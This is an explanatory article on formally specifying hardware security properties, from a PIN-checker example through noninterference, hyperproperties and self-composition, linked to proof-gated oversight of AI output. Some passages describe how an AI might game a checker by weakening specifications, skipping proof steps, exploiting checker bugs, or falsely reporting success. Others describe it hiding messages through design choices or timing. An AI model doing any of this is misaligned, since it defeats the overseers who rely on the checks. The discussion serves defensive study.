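# Formal specification of hardware security properties, and what it predicts for proving a restricted AI's output safe

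## Hardware specifications, secrets, and the restricted-AI question

Formal specification of hardware security means writing down, in mathematical logic, what a chip must keep secret and what it must protect from tampering, so that a program can either prove that a design complies or find a case where it fails. It grew out of the much more common practice of proving that a chip computes the right answers. Security is harder to handle this way, and the difficulty shows up even in very small circuits. Some people who work on AI safety are interested in this field because they want to accept the work of powerful AI systems only when it comes with a proof. Chip engineers have used formal tools for decades, so their record is good evidence on whether that plan can succeed.

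### Registers, gates and traces

A digital chip consists mostly of gates and registers. A gate is a tiny circuit that computes one logical operation on bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A register stores a few bits and changes its value only when the chip's clock ticks. The time between one tick and the next is a clock cycle. During each cycle, the gates compute what each register should hold next from the chip's inputs and the registers' current contents. At the next tick, the registers store those values.

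Engineers design modern chips by writing RTL (register-transfer level) code rather than specifying each gate by hand. The code specifies the registers and the logic that updates them each clock cycle. A synthesis program then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process, from written requirements to fabricated silicon. Engineers check the design at every stage because an error that reaches the factory can mean paying to make the chip again.

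A trace records the value of every input, register and output in each cycle of one run of the chip. A specification is a formula in a fixed logic that defines which behaviours are acceptable. Engineers usually write it as a set of assertions, each of which must hold throughout every trace, for example "every request gets an answer within ten cycles". The usual language for this is SystemVerilog Assertions, which about 80% of projects that verify with assertions use, according to Zheng and colleagues.

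The two main ways to check an assertion are simulation and model checking. Simulation runs the design on chosen inputs and reports any assertion that fails, so it covers only the traces those inputs produce. A model checker is a program that analyzes every trace the design could produce. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific trace in which the assertion fails. Sometimes it runs out of time or memory before finding either, because each extra bit of storage can double the number of states it has to consider. Partly for that reason, simulation still dominates in industry.

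The property engineers check most is functional correctness, which means that the design gives the specified output for every input. Although checking it is routine, achieving it is still difficult. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the chip projects surveyed reported that their first fabricated version worked, down from 14.4% in 2024. Logic errors are only one cause of such failures, but the figure suggests that functional correctness is not a solved problem on which security can simply build.

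### A circuit that checks a PIN

Suppose a keypad lock has four registers that hold the stored PIN, one digit each, and four more that hold the PIN somebody has just typed. When a signal called "start" goes to 1, the circuit compares the two PINs one digit per clock cycle. The output "done" goes to 1 for one cycle when the result is ready, and the output "ok" goes to 1 in that same cycle if all four digits match. The lock opens when "ok" is 1.

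Three assertions make up the functional specification:

```
done   |->  (ok == (typed == stored))
!done  |->  !ok
start  |->  ##[1:4] done
```

The arrow means "in any cycle where the left side holds, the right side must hold too". The first line requires that, whenever the circuit delivers a verdict, "ok" is 1 exactly when the typed PIN equals the stored one. The second line requires "ok" to be 0 the rest of the time. The third requires a verdict between one and four cycles after the start. All three assume that the circuit's surroundings don't change either PIN or send a new start while a comparison is running, and engineers have to write this assumption down too.

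Here are two designs. The early-exit checker stops at the first wrong digit and raises "done" immediately, with "ok" at 0. If it finds no wrong digit, it raises both outputs in cycle 4. The fixed-time checker has one extra register, a single bit that records whether any digit so far was wrong. It always goes through all four digits, raises "done" in cycle 4, and raises "ok" along with it only if no comparison failed. Suppose the stored PIN is 4719 and somebody types 4219:

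| Cycle after start | Typed and stored digit | Early-exit checker | Fixed-time checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 4 | done 0, ok 0 | done 0, ok 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 7 | **done 1**, ok 0 | done 0, ok 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | idle | done 0, ok 0 |
| 4 | 9 and 9 | idle | **done 1**, ok 0 |

Both designs meet the specification for every pair of PINs. The early-exit checker raises "done" only when it has just found a mismatch, so "ok" is correctly 0, or when it has matched all four digits, so "ok" is correctly 1. It always finishes by cycle 4. The fixed-time checker raises "done" only in cycle 4, when its extra bit and the last comparison together cover all four digits. A model checker would prove all three assertions for both designs.

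Yet the early-exit checker is much easier to break. An attacker who can tell in which cycle "done" rises tries first digits until the verdict comes later than cycle 1, then does the same for the second digit, and so on. Each digit takes at most ten tries, so the attacker needs at most 40 guesses, even though there are 10,000 possible PINs. The three assertions contain no mistake, but they allow the correct answer to arrive at any time within four cycles, and the attack exploits that variation in timing.

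### Secrets and observers

Ruling out the attack requires information that the functional specification didn't need, including the secret (here the stored PIN) and the observer, an assumed adversary defined by exactly which signals and timings they can see. The same design can be secure against one observer and not against another. Someone who sees only whether the door opens learns the same thing from both checkers, while someone who can count cycles learns more from the early-exit checker. Someone who measures the chip's power consumption may also learn something from the fixed-time checker. No assertion over RTL can address that, because RTL code describes bits and cycles, not power consumption.

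Security engineers divide such claims into confidentiality and integrity. *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2021), a survey of methods for following information through a chip, defines confidentiality as disclosure only to authorised parties, and integrity as keeping data correct, complete and free of unauthorised changes. Both can be stated as limits on where information flows. Confidentiality requires that secrets do not flow out. For example, a cryptographic key must never leave a protected region of memory. Integrity requires that untrusted data does not flow in, so an ordinary user's program must never change the system's configuration.

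Information flows from one place to another if changing the first can change the second. In the early-exit checker, changing the stored PIN can change the cycle in which "done" rises, so information flows from the PIN to "done" even though the checker never copies a digit of the PIN to an output.

The PIN checker can fail on integrity too. Suppose a bug in the keypad logic lets a fifth key press overwrite the first stored digit. An attacker can then choose that digit by pressing five keys. All three assertions still hold, because they compare the typed PIN with the registers' current contents and don't restrict how those contents got there.

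Hu and colleagues point out that the more detailed the description of a system, the more places there are where information can sit. At the operating-system level, these are files and users. At the gate level, they include every one-bit storage element on the chip, most of which no programmer can see. Anyone claiming that a secret stays put has to account for all of them.

A person must also write down which leak is acceptable, because no tool can work that out from the RTL. The strict form of confidentiality is noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs never changes what an observer of the public outputs sees. No useful PIN lock has this property, because its "ok" signal must depend on the stored PIN. Even the fixed-time checker reveals whether each guess was right.

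### An AI behind a checker

A restricted AI, as the term is used here, is an AI confined to a formal domain such as chip design, whose output people accept only if it meets a formal specification. People write the specification, and the AI proposes a design and, where necessary, a proof that the design meets it. A checker, which is an ordinary and ideally small program, accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the AI tries again. Only accepted designs leave the system. The specification is the only interface between the AI and everyone else, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found its answer.

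The arrangement relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Computer scientists have used this fact since the 1990s in proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) traces this method to George Necula's 1997 work.

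Several proposals apply the idea to AI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes proof-carrying code a basic component and divides the work into creating a specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. It argues that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds a world model, a formal description of the environment in which the output will operate. In its example of an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the world model contains the constraints on the program's inputs and a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, which plays the role of the observer. Von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) uses "scalable formal oversight" as a name for this family of ideas and mentions Quinn Dougherty among those who developed variants.

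The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds the idea through its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would check proofs supplied by a frontier model before an AI system could act in, say, an electricity grid. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than it once looked, and moves £18 million from training AI models into tools with which fleets of AI agents can produce verified software and hardware. The possible applications listed include RTL designs verified against architectural specifications. Ammann writes that as the proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit with care.

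Parts of this already exist in chip design, though sometimes with the roles reversed. In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) had language models write assertions for existing RTL modules. A commercial formal tool then returned "proven" or a counterexample for each assertion, and the model got up to five attempts to repair each one that failed. A restricted AI would use the same loop of proposing and checking, but its output would be checked against a trusted specification. Homs and colleagues instead take the existing design as correct and let the AI write the specification, so that later changes to the design, by people or by AI, cannot break it unnoticed. A restricted AI could not be allowed to write its own specification, because passing the check would then not show that its output was safe.

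*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) plans for this. Its AI agents write all the code and proofs, and it assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. An agent might weaken the specification until it is trivial, insert a keyword that makes the proof tool skip a missing step, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that no check supports. Deleting just the PIN checker's third assertion, which requires a verdict within four cycles, would let a circuit that never does anything meet the specification with a valid proof.

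Even with an intact specification, the AI can choose any behavior the specification leaves open. The three assertions refer only to "done" and "ok", so a checker that also copied the stored PIN to a spare output pin would satisfy all of them.

### Leaking and enabling harm

If the checker has accepted a design, someone about to use it would still want guarantees that the output leaks nothing and enables nothing harmful.

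Information can leak from the finished chip, as with the early-exit checker, or through the design file. A fixed-time checker can compare the four digits in any order, which gives 24 designs that are all correct and equally safe against a person counting cycles. An AI that had agreed on a code with somebody outside could send a message by choosing one of the 24. Releasing less of the AI's output limits how much can leak this way. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes the tightest version, in which a proof checker reports a single bit, whether the proof was correct, and discards the proof. That works for somebody who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but a customer who wants a chip needs the design, which may run to many thousands of lines.

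Leakage can still be defined precisely. Protected information starts at a source and must not reach a sink, so changing the source must never change the sink. Engineers can write this property as a formula, and for chips they have tools that check it. An AI is a much messier source than a row of registers, but we can at least write down what we would like to prove.

Comparing a circuit's runs cannot show whether its use is harmful. The fixed-time checker can lock a hospital's drug cabinet or a smuggler's warehouse, and its traces are identical in both because the difference lies outside the circuit. Von Hippel concedes in *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short case for scalable formal oversight, that the method covers only what people can prove or disprove, so it will not stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon. Dalrymple's answer in 2024 was to enlarge the formal model. He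 wrote that a specification referring only to an AI system's inputs and outputs can capture some worthwhile properties, but no physical kind of safety. To capture physical safety, the specification has to refer to a mathematical model of the system's operating environment, and teams of people have to audit that model before anyone relies on it.

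## Noninterference and why it cannot be stated about a single run

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of a system that leaks nothing. In its model, several people share a computer, each issuing commands and reading outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

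Most earlier work had treated security as access control, meaning rules about who may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate, and that people could build obviously insecure systems that obeyed them. The PIN lock has the same problem because its comparison circuit must read the stored PIN. Any sensible access rule therefore allows the reading, but it doesn't restrict what the circuit's timing then reveals.

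Rushby's restatement of the definition turns it into an experiment. Start the machine in its initial state and run any sequence of commands from all the users. Then let the observer issue one more command and note the output. Now go back to the initial state and run the same sequence again, but delete ("purge") every command from users who must not influence the observer. The observer's last command must produce the same output as before:

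```
output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, u)), a)
```

Here s0 is the initial state, α is the sequence of commands, u is the observer and a is the observer's last command. The equation must hold for every α and every a. Goguen and Meseguer's example is a file that does not exist at the start. If the users who can create, edit and delete it must not interfere with u, then u must always get the answer that the file does not exist, whatever those users have done.

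The equation covers every possible sequence of commands, and there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer therefore followed it with an "unwinding theorem", which reduces the claim to single steps. In Rushby's version, one groups together the states that look the same to an observer, then proves that the observer gets the same output in any two states in a group, that any command takes two states in a group to states that also share a group, and that a command from a forbidden user keeps the state in its group. Induction on the length of the sequence then proves the equation for all sequences. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, a survey of machine-checked security proofs, mentions that von Oheimb used a variant of Rushby's framework to reason about the Infineon SLE66, a commercial chip.

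Goguen and Meseguer noted that their approach does not address whether users are who they claim to be, or what people can infer by combining facts they are entitled to know. It also assumes that everything users learn from the system passes through its output function. They described four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

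### The definition for circuits

Goguen and Meseguer's model has users who issue commands. A chip has wires instead of users, and the secret is usually a value, such as a stored PIN, rather than the fact that somebody issued a command. So hardware engineers usually compare runs in which the secret has different values, instead of deleting commands.

A system can satisfy one of these versions and fail the other. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, examined a range of formally verified systems and found four categories of specification, all called "noninterference". They keep that name for the original version, which deletes commands, and call the version that changes the starting state "nonleakage". A system that hides the contents of a program's memory but reveals that the program has asked for more memory can satisfy nonleakage and still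 fail the original definition. Anyone who reads that a system "has been proved noninterfering" therefore needs to look at the formula to see which property was proved.

For circuits the formula is short. A combinational circuit has gates but no registers, so its output is a function f of its current public input p and secret input s. It satisfies noninterference if:

```
for all p, s, s′:   f(p, s) = f(p, s′)
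```

An AND gate with one public and one secret input fails noninterference, because the formula must hold for every public input. When the public input is 0, the output is always 0 and nothing leaks, but when it is 1, the output equals the secret.

A sequential circuit has registers, so the comparison is between traces. Write p(t, n) for the public inputs in cycle n of trace t, and o(t, n) for what the observer sees in that cycle:

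```
for all traces t, t′ and every cycle n:
  if p(t, i) = p(t′, i) for every i ≤ n, then o(t, n) = o(t′, n)
```

The secrets don't appear in this formula because they can take any value in either trace, including secrets already in registers when the run begins. All other registers must start with the same values in both traces.

For the PIN checkers, the public inputs are the typed PIN and "start", the secret is the stored PIN, and the observer sees "done" and "ok" in every cycle. If 4219 is typed into two copies of the early-exit checker, one storing 4719 and the other 5719, the first raises "done" in cycle 2 and the second in cycle 1. The observations differ in cycle 1, so the design violates noninterference.

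Timing needed no special treatment here, because a hardware trace has an entry for every clock cycle. Definitions for software often treat two runs as equal if the public values go through the same changes, however long each value lasts. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero and does nothing else. The program satisfies a standard two-run condition of this kind, yet anyone who times it can estimate the number.

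Chip designers often add early exits to handle easy cases faster. *Iodine* (v. Gleissenthall, Stefan and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that checks to the exact clock cycle whether a design's timing is free of the variation these exits cause. The tool verified several open-source designs in seconds and found two violations, one in a floating-point unit and one in a module for RSA encryption.

The fixed-time checker fails noninterference too. If 4219 is entered into two copies, one storing 4719 and the other 4219, both raise "done" in cycle 4, but "ok" is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Noninterference rejects both designs, although only the early-exit checker is vulnerable to the 40-guess attack, because the definition doesn't account for how much a design leaks. An engineer can assume a weaker observer who sees only "done". The fixed-time checker then passes and the early-exit checker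 still fails, but the proof doesn't cover what "ok" reveals. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the original observer and write an explicit exception that allows the design to reveal whether the guess was right.

### Three circuits

Engineers cannot express noninterference with the assertions they already use, however many they write. Proving this takes only three tiny circuits.

A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a design satisfies it if all the design's traces are in the set. Each assertion about the PIN checker is a trace property. Any list of assertions is also a trace property, because the traces that satisfy all of them also form a set.

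Consider circuits with one secret input bit, no public inputs, and one output bit that the observer sees. Each has two traces, one for each value of the secret:

| Circuit | Trace when the secret is 0 | Trace when the secret is 1 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always outputs 0 | secret 0, output 0 | secret 1, output 0 | holds |
| B, always outputs 1 | secret 0, output 1 | secret 1, output 1 | holds |
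| C, outputs the secret | secret 0, output 0 | secret 1, output 1 | fails |

Suppose a trace property P expressed noninterference, so that a circuit satisfies P exactly when it is noninterfering. A and B are both noninterfering, so P must contain both traces of each, which together cover all four combinations of secret and output. C's two traces are among these, so C satisfies P. But C outputs its secret, so it is not noninterfering, and P does not express noninterference.

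In the table, the trace "secret 0, output 0" belongs to both A and C, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the circuit leaks. That depends on what the circuit would have output with the other secret.

The proof leaves one way out, which is to use a trace property that is stricter than noninterference. "The output is always 0" guarantees that nothing leaks, at the price of rejecting B, which is just as harmless. For the PIN checker, an engineer could add this assertion:

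```
done == $past(start, 4)
```

The right-hand side is the value that "start" had four cycles earlier. Any design that meets this assertion has a "done" signal that depends only on "start", so the signal reveals nothing about the PIN. The fixed-time checker passes and the early-exit checker fails, and neither result requires comparing runs. This approach works well when somebody knows exactly what the observer should see in each cycle. On a processor, the observable signals depend on the program, the caches and much else, so writing down the right value for every cycle would nearly amount to designing the processor again.

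### Properties of a set of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) worked out the general theory in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set of traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each of which is the complete set of traces of one acceptable system. The noninterference hyperproperty for one-bit circuits contains A's pair of traces and B's pair, but not C's.

Hyperproperties can also express requirements other than secrecy. For example, a bound on the mean response time over all of a system's runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

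Clarkson and Schneider then extended the idea of safety from ordinary verification to hyperproperties. A safety property is a trace property whose violations show up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired afterwards. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is one, because nothing can undo the write once it has happened. A safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety for short, is a hyperproperty whose violations show up in a finite set of partial traces and cannot be repaired afterwards. It is k-safety if k partial traces are always enough to show a violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1.

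The two-trace formula for circuits is a 2-safety property. The two runs of the early-exit checker refute it by the end of cycle 1, whatever the checker does later. If a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and may output one share per run, showing that it reveals the whole secret may take k runs. If the number of shares has no upper limit, the requirement that the system not reveal the whole secret is still hypersafety, but it is not k-safety for any k.

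The number k matters in practice because, by a theorem in the same work, a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, run side by side as one larger system, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. For noninterference, two copies are enough, and engineers can check the pair with the tools they already have. This technique is called self-composition.

### Writing it in HyperLTL

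Tools need a fixed logic in which people can write such properties. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues proposed HyperLTL in 2014. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), a long-established logic for trace properties, by letting a formula refer to several traces at once. Noninterference for a circuit with one public input bit p and one observable output bit o looks like this:

```
∀π. ∀π′. (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(p_π ↔ p_π′)
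```

- π and π′ are variables that stand for traces, and ∀π means "for every trace π of the design". Two of these together range over all pairs of traces.
- o_π is the value of o in trace π, and o_π′ is its value in the same cycle of trace π′.
- ↔ means "has the same value as", and ¬ means "not".
- W is "weak until". The left side must hold in every cycle before the first one in which the right side holds, or forever if there is no such cycle.

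So in any two traces the outputs must agree in every cycle, at least until the public inputs differ. With more inputs and outputs, the formula has one comparison for each bit. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) gives a closely related formula called "observational determinism", in which the public inputs have to agree only at the start.

HyperLTL also has ∃π, "there is a trace π", and some definitions of secrecy need it. The best known is generalized noninterference, where h is the secret input, ∧ means "and", and G means "in every cycle":

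```
∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G( (h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (p_π′ ↔ p_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″) )
```

For any two traces, the system must have a third that combines the secrets of the first with the public inputs and outputs of the second, so nothing the observer sees rules out any secret. This version suits systems that can behave in several ways on the same inputs, which the two-trace formula would reject.

*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) shows that Goguen and Meseguer's original definition can be formalized in two ways. One requires every suitable pair of runs to look the same to the observer. The other requires every run to have a suitable partner that looks the same to the observer. The two are equivalent when each sequence of commands produces exactly one run, but not otherwise. They are equivalent for a finished RTL design, because its inputs and the initial contents of its registers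 determine everything that follows.

How hard these formulas are for a computer depends mostly on whether ∀ and ∃ both appear. Finkbeiner's overview collects the known results:

| Question | Formulas with only ∀ | Formulas with ∀ followed by ∃ |
|---|---|---|
| Does this design satisfy the formula? | decidable; memory grows with the logarithm of the number of states | decidable; memory is polynomial in the number of states |
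| Could any set of traces satisfy it? | decidable, as hard as for LTL | undecidable |
| Is there a design that satisfies it? | undecidable | undecidable |

The bounds in the first row depend on the number of states, which can be 2ⁿ for a circuit with n bits of registers. Memory logarithmic in the number of states is therefore proportional to n, which is no worse in principle than checking an ordinary assertion. Memory polynomial in the number of states is exponential in n, and each further alternation between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential.

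Practice has roughly followed the theory. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues described the algorithm in their 2014 prototype as impractical for real-world programs, and Lamport and Schneider considered both it and its successor impractical for formulas that contain an ∃. Finkbeiner describes a 2019 method that handles such formulas more efficiently by treating the check as a game. One player picks the ∀ traces step by step, and the other has to answer with the ∃ trace. A user can supply the second player's strategy by hand or have an algorithm search for it. Chip designers are still better off using formulas with only ∀ wherever possible.

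The last row matters to anyone who wants a machine to find a secure design, because no algorithm can always determine whether one exists. Limiting the size of the design makes the problem decidable. Real chips are limited in size, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Specifications that leave a choice open

Specifications are rarely as complete as finished designs. The third PIN assertion, for example, allowed a verdict in any of four cycles. Specification writers leave this room on purpose so that designers can find fast or cheap solutions. A design refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the design. If every trace the specification allows has some trace property, then every trace the design produces has it too, because the design's traces are a subset of the allowed ones. Functional correctness is a trace property, so it survives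 refinement, but confidentiality may not.

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor set aside its current program to deal with something urgent. Suppose the specification lets the processor take the interrupt at any instruction boundary, as long as it runs at most four more instructions first.

1. Under the specification, every boundary is possible with every secret key. Somebody who sees where the interrupt came learns nothing about the key, so the specification satisfies generalized noninterference.
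2. An engineer builds a processor that takes the interrupt after one instruction if the last bit of the key is 0, and after two if it is 1.
3. Every run of this processor obeys the specification. The interrupt always comes at a boundary and always in time, so all the functional assertions hold.
4. An observer who counts instructions can read off a bit of the key.

This can happen without malice. The engineer may have let the processor finish a multiplication before taking the interrupt, and the multiplication may happen only when the key bit is 1. An AI that wanted to send information out could deliberately use the same freedom over timing.

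Circuits A, B and C show the same thing. The specification "output any bit, whatever the secret" allows all four traces in the table, and it satisfies generalized noninterference because every secret occurs with every output. Circuit C keeps only two of these traces and violates generalized noninterference because it lacks the required trace with secret 0 and output 1. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives another example, in which a specification requires a function only to return an integer, so an implementation can satisfy it by returning the value of a secret variable.

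Barthe notes that the notion of refinement used for compiler correctness does not preserve security, and cites documented cases of compilers losing security properties between source code and machine code. The equivalent step in hardware is synthesis. Where the RTL marks a value as "don't care", synthesis can fill it in with whatever makes the circuit smallest, including a signal that depends on a secret.

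According to Clarkson and Schneider, the hyperproperties that refinement preserves are those closed under taking subsets, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. These include all hypersafety properties and the two-trace form of noninterference. Lamport and Schneider give a similar rule based on the formula's quantifiers. If the formula uses only ∀, refinement preserves it, because removing traces cannot create a pair that violates it. If it contains an ∃, refinement can remove a trace that the formula requires to exist.

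This helps only if the specification has the property to begin with, and the interrupt specification does not satisfy the two-trace formula, because it allows two traces with the same public inputs and different boundaries. We can therefore choose a definition that the open specification meets but a design refining it may not, or one that refinement would preserve but the open specification fails.

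One remedy is to close the specification so that it determines everything the observer can see. The two-trace formula then holds for the specification, and every refinement inherits it. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, did this for their confidentiality proof. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains that this works only if the specification contains all the information on which the system bases its decisions. For timing leaks, that includes the exact sequence of memory accesses, which a specification abstract enough to be useful usually leaves out.

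Engineers can also leave the choice open but forbid the secret from influencing it. The interrupt may come at any of the boundaries, but two runs with the same public inputs must take it at the same one. Always taking it at the next boundary satisfies this requirement, as does any rule that depends only on public data. The seL4 policy treats scheduling similarly. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the scheduler may influence every partition, but no partition may influence the scheduler, which follows a schedule fixed in advance. Each finished design needs an additional proof that the secret does not influence the choice, because meeting the functional specification does not guarantee this.

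A more ambitious remedy is to strengthen refinement itself. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example in which ordinary refinement fails to preserve security. Thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, but no information may flow back. In the specification, a message sent to a full queue silently disappears, while in one implementation the sender gets an error. The usual refinement proof still succeeds because it compares only the messages in the queues. But thread 2 can now signal to thread 1 by letting its queue fill up or emptying it, which creates a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

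Their method adds the condition that each step of the implementation must either change nothing the observing threads can distinguish, or correspond to a step of the specification that has the same effect on what they can distinguish and the same status under the security policy. If this condition holds and the specification is secure, the implementation is secure too. Sun and colleagues applied the method to message passing in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions, and found that two covert channels known from the single-core version were also in the multicore version. They proved a corrected version secure, and report that the security condition added little work to an ordinary refinement proof. Their model does not let threads observe timing, so an implementation could be proved secure and still leak through timing, as the early-exit checker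 does.

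## Proving noninterference by comparing two copies of a circuit

Self-composition turns noninterference into an ordinary assertion about two copies of a circuit. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk proposed it for software in 2004, and hardware engineers now use it as a standard way to prove that a design does not leak information.

### Two PIN locks in one circuit

The construction has five steps:

1. Put two copies of the design, A and B, side by side in one circuit.
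2. Wire the public inputs of both copies together, so that they always receive the same values.
3. Leave the secrets free, so that each copy can have any secret. All other registers start with the same values in both copies.
4. Assert that whatever the observer sees is the same in both copies in every cycle.
5. Give the combined circuit to an ordinary model checker.

For the PIN lock, with the stored PIN drawn as an input that stays constant during a run, this looks roughly as follows:

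```
pin_lock A (.start(start), .typed(typed), .stored(stored_A), .done(done_A));
pin_lock B (.start(start), .typed(typed), .stored(stored_B), .done(done_B));

assert  done_A == done_B
```

The first two lines create the copies, which receive the same "start" signal and typed PIN, but each has its own stored PIN. The last line describes an observer who sees only "done".

For the early-exit design, the model checker returns a counterexample, a single trace of both runs. It might be the pair from the previous section, where the copies store 4719 and 5719 and "done" differs in cycle 1. An engineer can replay the trace in a simulator and look for the logic that made the copies diverge. The counterexample does not show how bad the leak is. It would look much the same if the design revealed only one bit of the PIN, so somebody still has to work out that an attacker could recover the whole PIN in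 40 guesses.

The same construction can prove integrity if engineers let the untrusted data differ between the two copies and check whether the protected outputs match. *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. Engineers also compare two copies of a circuit to look for hardware trojans.

### Which registers always agree

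The fixed-time lock is noninterfering for an observer who sees only "done". The model checker has to prove this for runs of any length, so it searches for an inductive invariant, a statement about the registers that is true at the start, stays true after every possible clock cycle, and implies the assertion.

The assertion is not an inductive invariant by itself. Suppose each copy has a counter that is 0 when the lock is idle and otherwise holds the number of the digit being compared, and "done" rises when the counter reaches 4. Consider a state where A's counter is 2 and B's is 3. Both "done" signals are 0, so the assertion holds, but one cycle later B raises "done" and A does not. The circuit can never reach this state, but nothing in the assertion excludes it. The proof needs one more fact:

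```
count_A == count_B
```

Both counters start at 0. Each counter's next value depends only on its current value and on "start", which is the same in both copies, so the counters stay equal. Equal counters give equal "done" signals, which completes the proof.

A relational invariant is a statement that relates registers in one copy to registers in the other, such as an equality between them. Some registers aren't always equal across the copies. If somebody types 4219, the bit that records a wrong digit becomes 1 in a copy that stores 4719 and stays 0 in a copy that stores 4219. A proof that claimed the two bits were equal would fail, so the model checker must find out which registers always agree, and a processor has thousands of registers.

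Some registers need to hold equal values in the two copies only part of the time. A buffer may have to match during a transaction but may hold leftover secret data afterwards, when nothing reads it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, describe this as common in hardware proofs. The invariant then has the form "if the transaction is active, the two buffers are equal", and the model checker has to find the condition as well as which registers must match.

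### What the second copy costs

Two copies have twice as many register bits, which squares the number of possible states. A circuit with 100 bits of registers has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, and its self-composition has up to 2²⁰⁰.

The usual algorithm for these proofs, IC3 (also called PDR), finds a group of states that could lead to a violation, shows that the circuit cannot reach them, and adds a clause that excludes them, so it never has to list the states one by one. Each clause is about particular bits, for example "bit 0 of A's counter is 1 and bit 0 of B's is 0". Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecIC3* that proving two registers equal takes two of these clauses for every bit, so a pair of 64-bit registers needs 128. The algorithm also doesn't use the fact that the combined circuit contains two copies of the same design. After excluding a group of states because of something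 in copy A, it repeats nearly the same work for copy B.

To see where the checking effort goes, Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, ran rIC3, a leading open-source model checker, on two copies of a small version of BOOM, an open-source processor that executes instructions out of order. They stopped it after an hour and sorted the candidate invariants it had produced. Over 70% were not relational, meaning they described how parts of a single copy fit together, such as entries in the table of unfinished instructions. Most of these had no bearing on whether the processor leaked.

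Tracking the secret with taint bits avoids duplicating the circuit. However, taint can reach an output even when no information about the secret does, as Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*.

### Starting from any state

A leak in a processor may appear only after a long, specific sequence of instructions. Bounded model checking starts at reset and explores a fixed number of cycles, so to find such a leak it would have to simulate the whole sequence in two copies of the processor.

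Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC), which Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, starts in the middle instead. Both copies begin in the same arbitrary state and differ only in the contents of a protected memory location:

```
assume  at cycle t:      all registers match across the copies
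                         all memory matches, except the secret
prove   at cycle t + k:  all registers still match
```

The solver checks every possible state at cycle t, so a successful proof over a few cycles holds whatever the processor did before. The proof also covers every program an attacker might run, because the property doesn't specify a program.

Even in a secure design, the secret often reaches some internal buffer, so Fadiheh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counterexample. A P-alert means the secret has affected a register no program can read. An L-alert means it has affected something a program can observe, including the timing of visible changes. Any leak must cause a P-alert within one cycle, because the secret has to enter some register first. After a P-alert, an engineer either proves that the secret can spread no further or changes the design.

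They tested the method on RocketChip, an open-source processor that executes instructions in order, after making small changes that each opened a leak. The first allowed an attack they named Orc. It took 17 changed lines in a design of about 250,000, and the change made the processor faster. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker's program writes to one line of the cache (a small, fast memory), chosen as a guess at the secret.
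2. It tries to load the secret, which it has no permission to read.
3. Its next instruction uses the loaded value as an address. The processor cancels both instructions, but the cache has already received the request.
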